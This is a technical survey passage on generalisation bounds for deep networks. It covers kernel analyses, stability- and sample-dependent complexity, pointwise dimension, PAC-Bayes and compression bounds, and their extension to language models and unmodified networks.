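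In general, let $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $H$. Then $y^\top H^{-1}y=\sum_i\langle v_i,y\rangle^2/\lambda_i$, which is small if the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, so for them $y^\top H^{-1}y$ averages $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$. The eigenvalues add up to $n/2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their reciprocals add up to at least $2n$. The bound for random labels is therefore typically at least 2 for any set of images.

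Arora and colleagues computed the measure for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors. The measure and the test error both rose as more of the labels were replaced with random ones. The eigenvectors also explain why training takes longer on random labels. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, so the error shrinks most slowly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

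The theory requires very wide networks. Ignoring constants, the theorem on training speed needs more than $n^7$ units for $n$ training examples, or $10^{28}$ units for 10,000 examples. Nagarajan and Kolter add that such bounds rely on a carefully chosen small learning rate or a large batch size. The approach is still in use. *A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two-layer networks that generate images.

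A more basic limitation of the kernel analysis is that it keeps the features fixed. If the labels are $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ for a vector $\theta$ of length 10, Arora and colleagues prove that the main term is at most 0.19 for 50,000 examples. For the labels $\langle\theta,x\rangle^2$, the same theorem gives an upper bound of 3.8. A network that learned the direction $\theta$ would then have a simple one-dimensional problem to solve, but the kernel analysis does not account for this learning.

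The impossibility result for two-sided uniform convergence applies to this method because the bound covers a whole ball of networks. Nagarajan and Kolter's infinitely wide network is itself a kernel method. Their linear example with memorised noise also shows the failure. The shortest weight vector that fits that example's labels exactly points in nearly the same direction as the trained one and has a squared length of about $n/36$. The inputs have a squared length of about 32, so the corresponding bound is $2\sqrt{32/36}\approx1.9$ for every $n$, although the true error is 0.004%.

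### Classes that depend on the sample

Another approach lets the sample $S$ determine the hypothesis class, which we write as $\mathcal F_S$. Practitioners do this when they learn features from the training images and then choose a classifier that uses those features.

The usual symmetrisation proof swaps training examples with ghost examples and assumes that the class stays the same. It fails for such a class because a swap also changes $\mathcal F_S$. If $\mathcal F_S$ contains only the trained function, for example, its Rademacher complexity is zero, so applying the theorem anyway would imply a negligible generalisation gap even for an algorithm that memorises random labels. Replacing $\mathcal F_S$ with the union of the classes for all possible samples makes the proof valid again, but for a network that can fit any labels, the union is as rich as the unrestricted class.

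Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, let the class change with the signs. Take a sample $S$ and a ghost sample $S'$, and let $S_\sigma$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$ wherever $\sigma_i=-1$. Their complexity is

$$\mathfrak R_n^\diamond=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_{S,S',\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_{S_\sigma}}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(f,z_i')\Big].$$

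Ghost examples in the training sample $S_\sigma$ get a minus sign and the rest get a plus sign, so the sum compares the loss on fresh examples with the loss on training examples. If the class contains only the trained function, $2\mathfrak R_n^\diamond$ is exactly the expected generalisation gap. The definition is then correct but circular, so a useful bound needs a separate argument that the complexity is small.

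The second ingredient is stability. A family of classes is $\beta$-stable if, whenever two samples differ in one example, every function in one class has a counterpart in the other whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ on every possible example. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F_S$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+2\mathfrak R_n^\diamond+(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

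The factor $1+2\beta n$ comes from McDiarmid's inequality, because changing one example changes the class as well as the training error. For a fixed class, $\beta=0$ and the bound is the standard one. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 0.02 if $\beta=1/n$, but 0.69 if $\beta=0.001$.

The theorem applies to bagging, which trains many models on small random subsets of the data and averages their predictions, here with weights that may depend on the whole sample. Suppose each model sees 10 of 50,000 examples, no model gets more than twice the average weight, and the predictions and the absolute error lie between 0 and 1. Even if the individual models are completely unstable, the bound on the gap approaches 0.44 as the number of models grows. With 100 examples per model, the bound is above 3 unless the individual models are stable. Foster and colleagues also cover learned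 features and distillation (training a simple model to imitate a complex one), but only if the first stage of training is stable to within order $1/n$, which they do not prove for deep networks.

The impossibility result does not cover these bounds, because $\mathcal F_S$ need not contain the functions learned on other samples. But if $\mathcal F_S$ contains only the trained classifier, the stability condition fails in the same linear example. The classifier misclassifies a noise-negated copy of a training example. If we replace the original example in the training set and retrain, the margin on the copy becomes about 4 and the loss falls from 1 to 0. So $\beta=1$ and the bound is vacuous, even though such copies almost never occur.

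### Training on mixtures of two samples

*Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2023) avoids the stability condition. Its class consists of the algorithm's outputs on all $2^n$ mixtures of a sample and a ghost sample, where a mixture takes its $i$-th example from the $i$-th position of either sample. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples only rearranges the mixtures, so the class stays the same.

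The standard proof begins by replacing the trained function with the worst function in the class. Sachs and colleagues instead begin by writing the expected gap as the difference between the trained function's errors on the two samples. They then introduce the random swaps, and only afterward take the maximum over the $2^n$ outputs. The expected gap is therefore at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the finite class of these outputs.

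Applying Massart's lemma to $2^n$ distinct outputs gives no useful bound, so the approach helps only if many mixtures lead to the same or nearly the same function. This happens, for example, when the algorithm's output depends on only $k$ of its training examples. An algorithm that places a threshold at the leftmost positive example has $k=1$. The complexity is then at most $\sqrt{k\ln(2en/k)/(2n)}$, which for 50,000 examples limits the expected gap to 0.02 for $k=1$ and 0.18 for $k=100$.

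Stochastic gradient descent is another case if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards at no less than a fixed rate). Each step then brings any two weight vectors closer together by a constant factor, so the early steps hardly affect the result. Each step uses an example from one sample or the other, so if only the last $k$ steps matter, there are at most $2^k$ noticeably different outputs. With 50,000 examples and weights confined to a region of diameter 1, the main term of the bound is 0.16 if distances shrink by 10% per step and 0.50 if they shrink by 1%. This result does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not strongly convex.

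Sachs and colleagues also bound the complexity using the fractal dimension of the set of outputs, which measures how fast the number of balls needed to cover the set grows as the balls shrink. Their bound does not need the extra, potentially infinite term that earlier bounds of this type included for the statistical dependence between the outputs and the data.

The bound on the expected gap can succeed where two-sided uniform convergence fails. In the linear example with 100,000 noise coordinates per training example, a classifier trained on any mixture has a margin of about 36 on the examples in that mixture and about 4 on the rest. Even for the worst of the $2^n$ mixtures, at most about 0.5% of the margins fall below zero, so the complexity is at most about 0.005 and the bound on the expected gap is about 0.01.

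The version that holds with high probability fails in this example. An unstable algorithm rules out McDiarmid's inequality for the gap itself, so Sachs and colleagues use the largest complexity over all pairs of samples that can occur:

$$\mathrm{err}(f_S)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f_S)\le4\,\sup_{S,S'}\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}n}.$$

One possible ghost sample is nearly the original sample with its noise negated. A classifier trained on a mixture of the two gets an original example right only if the mixture includes that example. Different mixtures therefore produce every possible pattern of errors on the original sample, so the complexity is $1/2$ and the bound is above 2.

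### Pointwise dimension

All of these methods still measure the complexity of a class. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained function its own complexity. They start from a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over functions that we choose before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of $f$ at scale $\varepsilon$ is

$$\Delta_\varepsilon(f)=\ln\frac1{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))},$$

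where $B(f,\varepsilon)$ is the set of functions within distance $\varepsilon$ of $f$. For thresholds between 0 and 1, let the distance be the share of inputs on which two thresholds disagree, with uniform inputs and a uniform prior. A ball of radius 0.01 has a prior probability of 0.02, so the dimension is $\ln50\approx3.9$. At a radius of 0.1 it is only 1.6. A prior concentrated near $1/2$ would lower the dimension there and raise it elsewhere.

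The theorem measures distance by the root-mean-square difference in loss, adding the mean squares on the sample and on the distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)\le C\left(\inf_\varepsilon\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_\varepsilon(f)}n}\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\ln(2n)/\delta)}n}\right)$$

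for some constant $C$. The proof bounds the average gap over the ball, which is easier if the ball has a large prior probability, and pays $\varepsilon$ for the difference between $f$ and its neighbours. A second version combines many scales in an integral, as Dudley's bound does. Dudley's bound uses covering numbers, which correspond to the largest pointwise dimension in the class under the best prior.

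The impossibility result does not rule out a small bound here, because the distance depends on the observed sample. In the linear example, suppose the prior puts all its weight on the classifier that uses only the signal. This classifier and the trained one both get every training example right and disagree on only 0.004% of new examples, so their distance is about 0.006, and the trained classifier's pointwise dimension at that scale is zero. On the noise-negated sample, the two classifiers disagree on every example, and the trained classifier has infinite dimension at every scale below 1. The bound is therefore small for the sample that produced the classifier and large for the noise-negated sample. Choosing this prior requires knowing the signal's direction.

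### The effective rank of learned features

For a deep network, the difficulty is to choose a prior that gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of weights nobody has trained yet. Li and Xu first compare two networks by changing one layer at a time. If we add $E_1$ and $E_2$ to the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ of two linear layers, their product changes by exactly

$$(W_2+E_2)E_1+E_2W_1.$$

In the last term, the change $E_2$ acts only on the features that the trained first layer produces. If those features span 12 of 4,096 dimensions, weight changes in the remaining dimensions don't affect the network's outputs on the sample.

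The prior picks a number of directions at random, then the directions, then weights along them. For a layer with $d_{l-1}$ inputs and $d_l$ outputs, finding $r$ directions costs about $d_{l-1}r$, and finding the weights costs about $d_lr$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l},$$

where $r_l$ is the effective dimension of the features entering layer $l$. It is close to their effective rank, the number of directions in which they vary by more than the chosen scale, with a logarithmic weight for each direction. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and $r_l=12$ contributes about 98,000 to the sum, compared with 16.8 million weights. When the features have low rank, products of layer norms enter only through logarithms.

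Li and Xu call the full sum, including its logarithms, the Riemannian dimension. They computed it for fully connected networks on MNIST, varying the width of seven of the nine hidden layers, and for ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10. The fourth column of the table is the square root of the Riemannian dimension divided by the sample size.

| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | Complexity term | Generalisation gap |
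|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 33 | 2.1% |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 53.2 million | 30 | 1.9% |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48.0 million | 28 | 2.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13 | 7.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 10.0 million | 14 | 7.0% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 7 | 5.8% |

The bound is vacuous for every network, even without its constant factors, but its trend is better than that of earlier measures. On MNIST, the Riemannian dimension falls by a quarter while the number of parameters grows almost twentyfold. The spectrally normalised bound is above $10^{15}$ at every width. Among the ResNets, both the dimension and the generalisation gap mostly fall with depth. On MNIST the gap shows no clear trend, so the MNIST networks provide little evidence that the measure predicts generalisation.

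In the widest MNIST network, the inputs to the last six layers had effective ranks between 12 and 22 out of 4,096, and in ResNet-110 most layers had an effective rank of zero. A rank of zero means that, at the chosen scale $\varepsilon$, the calculation treats any change to that layer's weights as negligible. But the bound also adds $\varepsilon$, which the table leaves out, so a coarser scale lowers the rank only by increasing that term. The calculation also treats the ResNets as fully connected and uses products of spectral norms in place of the networks' local sensitivity.

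Computing the bound from the training sample alone requires a further condition. The unconditional theorem uses the features' average behaviour on new data, which the sample does not reveal. To replace it with the observed features, two things must hold:

- In the directions that the training features use, the features of new data must not be larger by more than a constant factor.
- In all other directions, the features of new data must stay below roughly the scale at which the bound ignores them.

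Both must hold for every layer, every scale and every setting of the weights up to a norm limit, including settings that training would never reach. Li and Xu leave open whether this requirement follows from simpler properties of the features. Their experiments use the observed features, so the reported values give valid bounds only if the requirement holds. Li and Xu suggest splitting the sample as another possible approach.

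The bound based on feature ranks also loses the advantage that pointwise dimension had in the linear example. It depends on the norm of the weights and the inner products between inputs, and negating the noise in every training example changes neither, so the bound must be vacuous in that example, like the norm bounds. The training inputs occupy about $n$ directions, so the complexity term is of order $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of noise coordinates. The impossibility result doesn't cover the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because Li and Xu trained them with weight decay.

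## Bounding a simpler stand-in for the network

Li and Xu's bound was above 1 for every deep network they measured, and Lei and Xie's path-norm bound stays below 1 only for two-layer networks. Most of the non-vacuous bounds computed for deep networks apply to a stand-in for the trained network, either a copy with random noise in its weights or a version compressed to a small file. The proofs of these bounds do not use Rademacher complexity.

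### Random weights and the PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory studies randomised classifiers, which draw new weights from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. The learner may choose $Q$ after seeing the data but must fix a second distribution, the prior $P$, beforehand. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}.$$

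If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region of prior probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, so it is smaller for a large region of good weights than for a small one.

McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. In the form that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$:

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

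The proof never takes a supremum over the class. Let $\Delta(f)$ be the generalisation gap of $f$. For a single fixed $f$, the average of $e^{2n\Delta(f)^2}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over $f\sim P$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim P}\,e^{2n\Delta(f)^2}\le\frac{2\sqrt n}\delta.$$

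The first step that depends on $Q$ is Jensen's inequality, which gives $\mathbb E_Q[g]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^g]$ for any function $g$. Setting $g=2n\Delta^2$ bounds the average of $\Delta^2$ under $Q$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the theorem follows.

Functions with a large gap still contribute to the bound, but only in proportion to their prior probability, whereas the Rademacher proof replaces the trained function with the worst one in the class. The drawback is that the bound requires noise in the weights, because if $Q$ puts all its probability on one setting of real-valued weights, its divergence from a continuous prior is infinite.

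In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to compute what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They trained the networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then added independent Gaussian noise to each trained weight and adjusted each weight's mean and variance by gradient descent to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

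| Network | Weights | Test error, original | Test error, noisy | Bound, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

The smallest of these networks had a divergence of 5,144, or about 0.01 per weight. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131, and the complexity term alone was 1.35. The formula above would give 24.5% for the first row. Dziugaite and Roy got 16.1% from a version of the theorem that is tighter when the training error is close to zero. A bound computed from held-out images was about 3%.

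### Counting bits

Noise is unnecessary if the weights come from a countable set, because a single function can then have positive prior probability. Suppose a code that we fix in advance describes $f$ in $\ell$ bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. The numbers $2^{-\ell}$ then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound that gives $f$ a failure probability of $\delta2^{-\ell}$ yield

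$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ell\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the finite-class bound with $\ell\ln2$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal F|$. The class can be enormous, as long as the function that training returns has a short description.

For example, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed a small network for MNIST to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.13, so the compressed network's true error is at most about 13 percentage points above its training error. Lotfi and colleagues used a sharper version of the theorem and reported a bound of 11.6% on the true error itself.

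The bound also depends on the labels, as any useful bound must. Random labels from ten classes carry $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits each, so describing a network that fits all $n$ of them typically takes at least about $3.3n$ bits under any code. At that length, the square root in the bound is at least $\sqrt{(\ln10)/2}\approx1.07$ for every $n$. A much shorter description may capture the patterns in true labels.

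### Compressing trained networks

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, gave one reason why trained networks should be compressible. They took a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and added noise to one layer at a time, with the noise's norm set to 10% of the norm of the layer's input. The relative error shrank rapidly in the later layers, so the network can tolerate some inaccuracy in each layer's weights.

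Their compression algorithm fixes $k$ random matrices with entries of $\pm1$ before seeing the data. For each weight matrix, it stores only the $k$ inner products with these random matrices. Multiplying each random matrix by its inner product and averaging the results approximately recovers the weights, with an error that behaves like Gaussian noise. Suppose the compressed network has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each, and its scores are within $\gamma$ of the original's on every training image. Then the compressed network's true error is at most the fraction of training images on which the original's margin is below $\gamma$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{q\ln r/n}$.

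For VGG-19, the analysis reduced one late layer from 2.36 million weights to about 22,700 effective parameters. But it assigned an early layer with 590,000 weights 3.46 million effective parameters, almost six times its actual number of weights. These counts leave out constants, logarithms and factors of depth, but even without them, the early layer alone contributes about 8 to the bound for 50,000 images. The best of the earlier norm-based measures corresponds to about $10^{15}$ parameters, which would contribute about 140,000.

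*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained error bounds below 100% with a standard procedure for training and compressing networks. The bounds were 46% on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet, where random guessing has an error of 99.9%. The paper calls these bounds far from tight. It estimates that the bound would become sharp if a network with 10% training error and 30% test error could fit into 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. The formula above would then give a bound of about 36%.

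Lotfi and colleagues reduced the compressed size for ImageNet from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes by training in a random low-dimensional subspace. They write the full weight vector as $\theta=\theta_0+Pw$, where $\theta_0$ is the initialisation, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and the short vector $w$ contains all the trained parameters. A random seed reproduces $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the code only has to describe $w$. They round the entries of $w$ to a few learned values and encode common values in fewer bits. The table gives their bounds on the error of the compressed networks.

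| Data set | Prior independent of the data | After pretraining on other data | Prior from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

With the ImageNet network compressed to 46.3 kilobytes, the complexity term is about 0.32, so most of the bound of about 94% comes from the compressed network's errors on its training images.

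The bounds in the last column look the best, but they explain the least about learning. To get them, Lotfi and colleagues train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on that network and compute the bound on the remaining data. The best bound often comes from barely changing the network after the first stage, which makes it essentially a held-out test of that first network. They found that a plain Hoeffding bound on the held-out data matched or beat earlier published bounds that used data-dependent priors. They conclude that only priors independent of the data can fully explain learning.

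Compressibility depends on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks were more compressible than fully connected ones of equal size, but lost this advantage when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels. With shuffled labels, every error bound was 100%. However, the bounds favour networks with fewer parameters, even though larger networks often generalise better.

### Language models

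The theorem needs independent examples, and the words within a document are not independent. Each document can be treated as one example instead, but modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues still obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2024. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), they had to compress the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

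A second bound from 2024 counts tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model predicts one at a time. It keeps the text before each token fixed and asks how the loss would change if the next token were drawn again. Let $C$ be the model's compressed size in nats (units of $1/\ln2\approx1.44$ bits) divided by the number of training tokens. The 2024 bound on the gap is proportional to $\sqrt C$. Finzi and colleagues replaced the leading term with one proportional to $C$, using an inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies. Their limit on the gap is

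$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{quantisation gap},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $\Sigma$ measures the variation of the loss. The loss on a single token can be arbitrarily large, so the proof mixes the predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which adds $\sqrt{2C}$. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. With 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, $C$ is about 0.1. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. A leading term proportional to $\sqrt C$ would have been about 2.5. The training loss is around 2 nats per token, so the bound on the loss is about 3.8, well below the 10.8 of uniform guessing. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about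 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to about 45.

They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because it no longer worked after the rounding. The loss variation and the quantisation gap shrink as the models grow, but together they contribute only a fraction of a nat to the bound. The two largest terms stay constant when the bits per weight and the tokens per parameter are fixed.

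A different estimate of the compressed size would make those terms shrink as well. Finzi and colleagues estimate the information a model learns by adding up the drop in loss on each training token, from when the model first processes it to the end of training. This estimate grew only like $N^{0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. It gives worse bounds than 4-bit rounding for the models tested, though extrapolation suggests it would give better ones somewhere above 20 to 30 billion parameters. It is also not a strict upper limit on the compressed size, because it subtracts an estimate of the information left in the data, and that estimate could be too high.

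The guarantee applies to the rounded model with smoothed predictions, not the original model, and it covers only new tokens in contexts from the training set, not performance on new documents.

### Returning to the original network

These bounds apply to the stand-ins, not to the networks that people train and use. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their theorem. Their definition of compressibility compares the original and compressed networks only on the training images, so an original network could satisfy it and still be wrong on every other image. In Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST experiments, the original networks had lower test errors than the noisy ones, but the theorem behind their bounds does not guarantee this.

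*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2018 bound to the original network. With high probability over its random choices, the compression must also preserve the output on unseen inputs whenever certain measurements of the network on those inputs are no larger than on the training set. One such measurement is how much the ReLUs shrink the activations. The network must also respond almost linearly to the compression noise on every training example.

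If all training margins exceed $\gamma$, their bound is of order $q/n$ instead of $\sqrt{q/n}$, where $q$ is the effective number of parameters, up to logarithms. This improves the bound only if $q$ is smaller than $n$. They say the result extends to convolutional networks but do not give the details. With the VGG-19 figures, the early layer alone would then contribute about 69 to the bound, before unspecified constants.

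Bazinet and colleagues instead measure how often the two networks disagree, much as Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy compared a classifier with a surrogate. The original $f$ can be wrong only where the stand-in $g$ is wrong or the two differ, so

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathrm{err}(g)+P\big(f(x)\ne g(x)\big).$$

We can bound the first term with a compression or PAC-Bayes bound, and the second using images not used in training, which don't need labels. The original network was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%.

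| Stand-in | Its test error | Bound on the stand-in | Bound on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 15.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Noisy network | 11.3% | 14.0% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on a random subset | not given | not given | 17.4% |

For comparison, a norm-based bound on the same network was $3.8\times10^{21}$%. The compressed network's bound is loose partly because it counts some mistakes twice. An image that the compressed network gets wrong and the original gets right counts as both an error and a disagreement. The compressed network's test error is 9.1 points above the original's, so the two must disagree on at least 9.1% of the test images. Even with unlimited data, the bound could not fall below about 24%.

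The objection to data-dependent priors applies here too. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed network on half of the training set. The part they then compressed took up only about 0.03 kilobytes and hardly improved the network. The best result in the table comes from the random subset, where the guarantee for the stand-in comes from an ordinary held-out test. After removing a validation set, they also set aside a fifth of the training data to measure disagreement.

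Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010. The loss appears to depend only on the probability the model gives the correct label. If so, always giving both labels a probability of one half would achieve a loss of 0.08, which is better than the GPT-2 bound. However, they also report bounds on the classification error that are below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, for both models.

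Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, later obtained tighter bounds for unmodified networks. Their stand-in classifies an image by a majority vote among the training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer. They divide the training set into five parts and train a new network without each part in turn. The bound on the original network adds up three error rates, each with a margin for sampling error:

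- how often the vote gives the wrong label on the held-out part;
- how often the vote disagrees with the network trained without that part;
- how often that network disagrees with the original on separate, unlabelled images.

| Network trained from scratch | Data set | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
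| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

These bounds cover the trained network itself, but the paper's bound of 23.1% on ImageNet covers only the vote among neighbours. That vote uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on other images, and requires no retraining.

For networks trained from scratch, the method requires five additional training runs and a set of unlabelled images. It is also a form of held-out testing. The held-out parts have labels, so we could directly measure each retrained network's error on them. That error is never more than the sum of the first two rates, so using the vote can only loosen the bound. With labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that Göring and colleagues used to measure disagreement, an ordinary test would put the ResNet-50's error below 5%.

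The vote is more useful for diagnosis. Göring and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the activations of same-class images apart. Training accuracy on SVHN stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards chance and the vote got worse too. They also found that the features withstand noise in the weights better than the final predictions do. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, but a vote based on the same noisy network's features was still right 84% of the time. This may be one reason PAC-Bayes bounds, which require the whole network to tolerate noise, are often loose.
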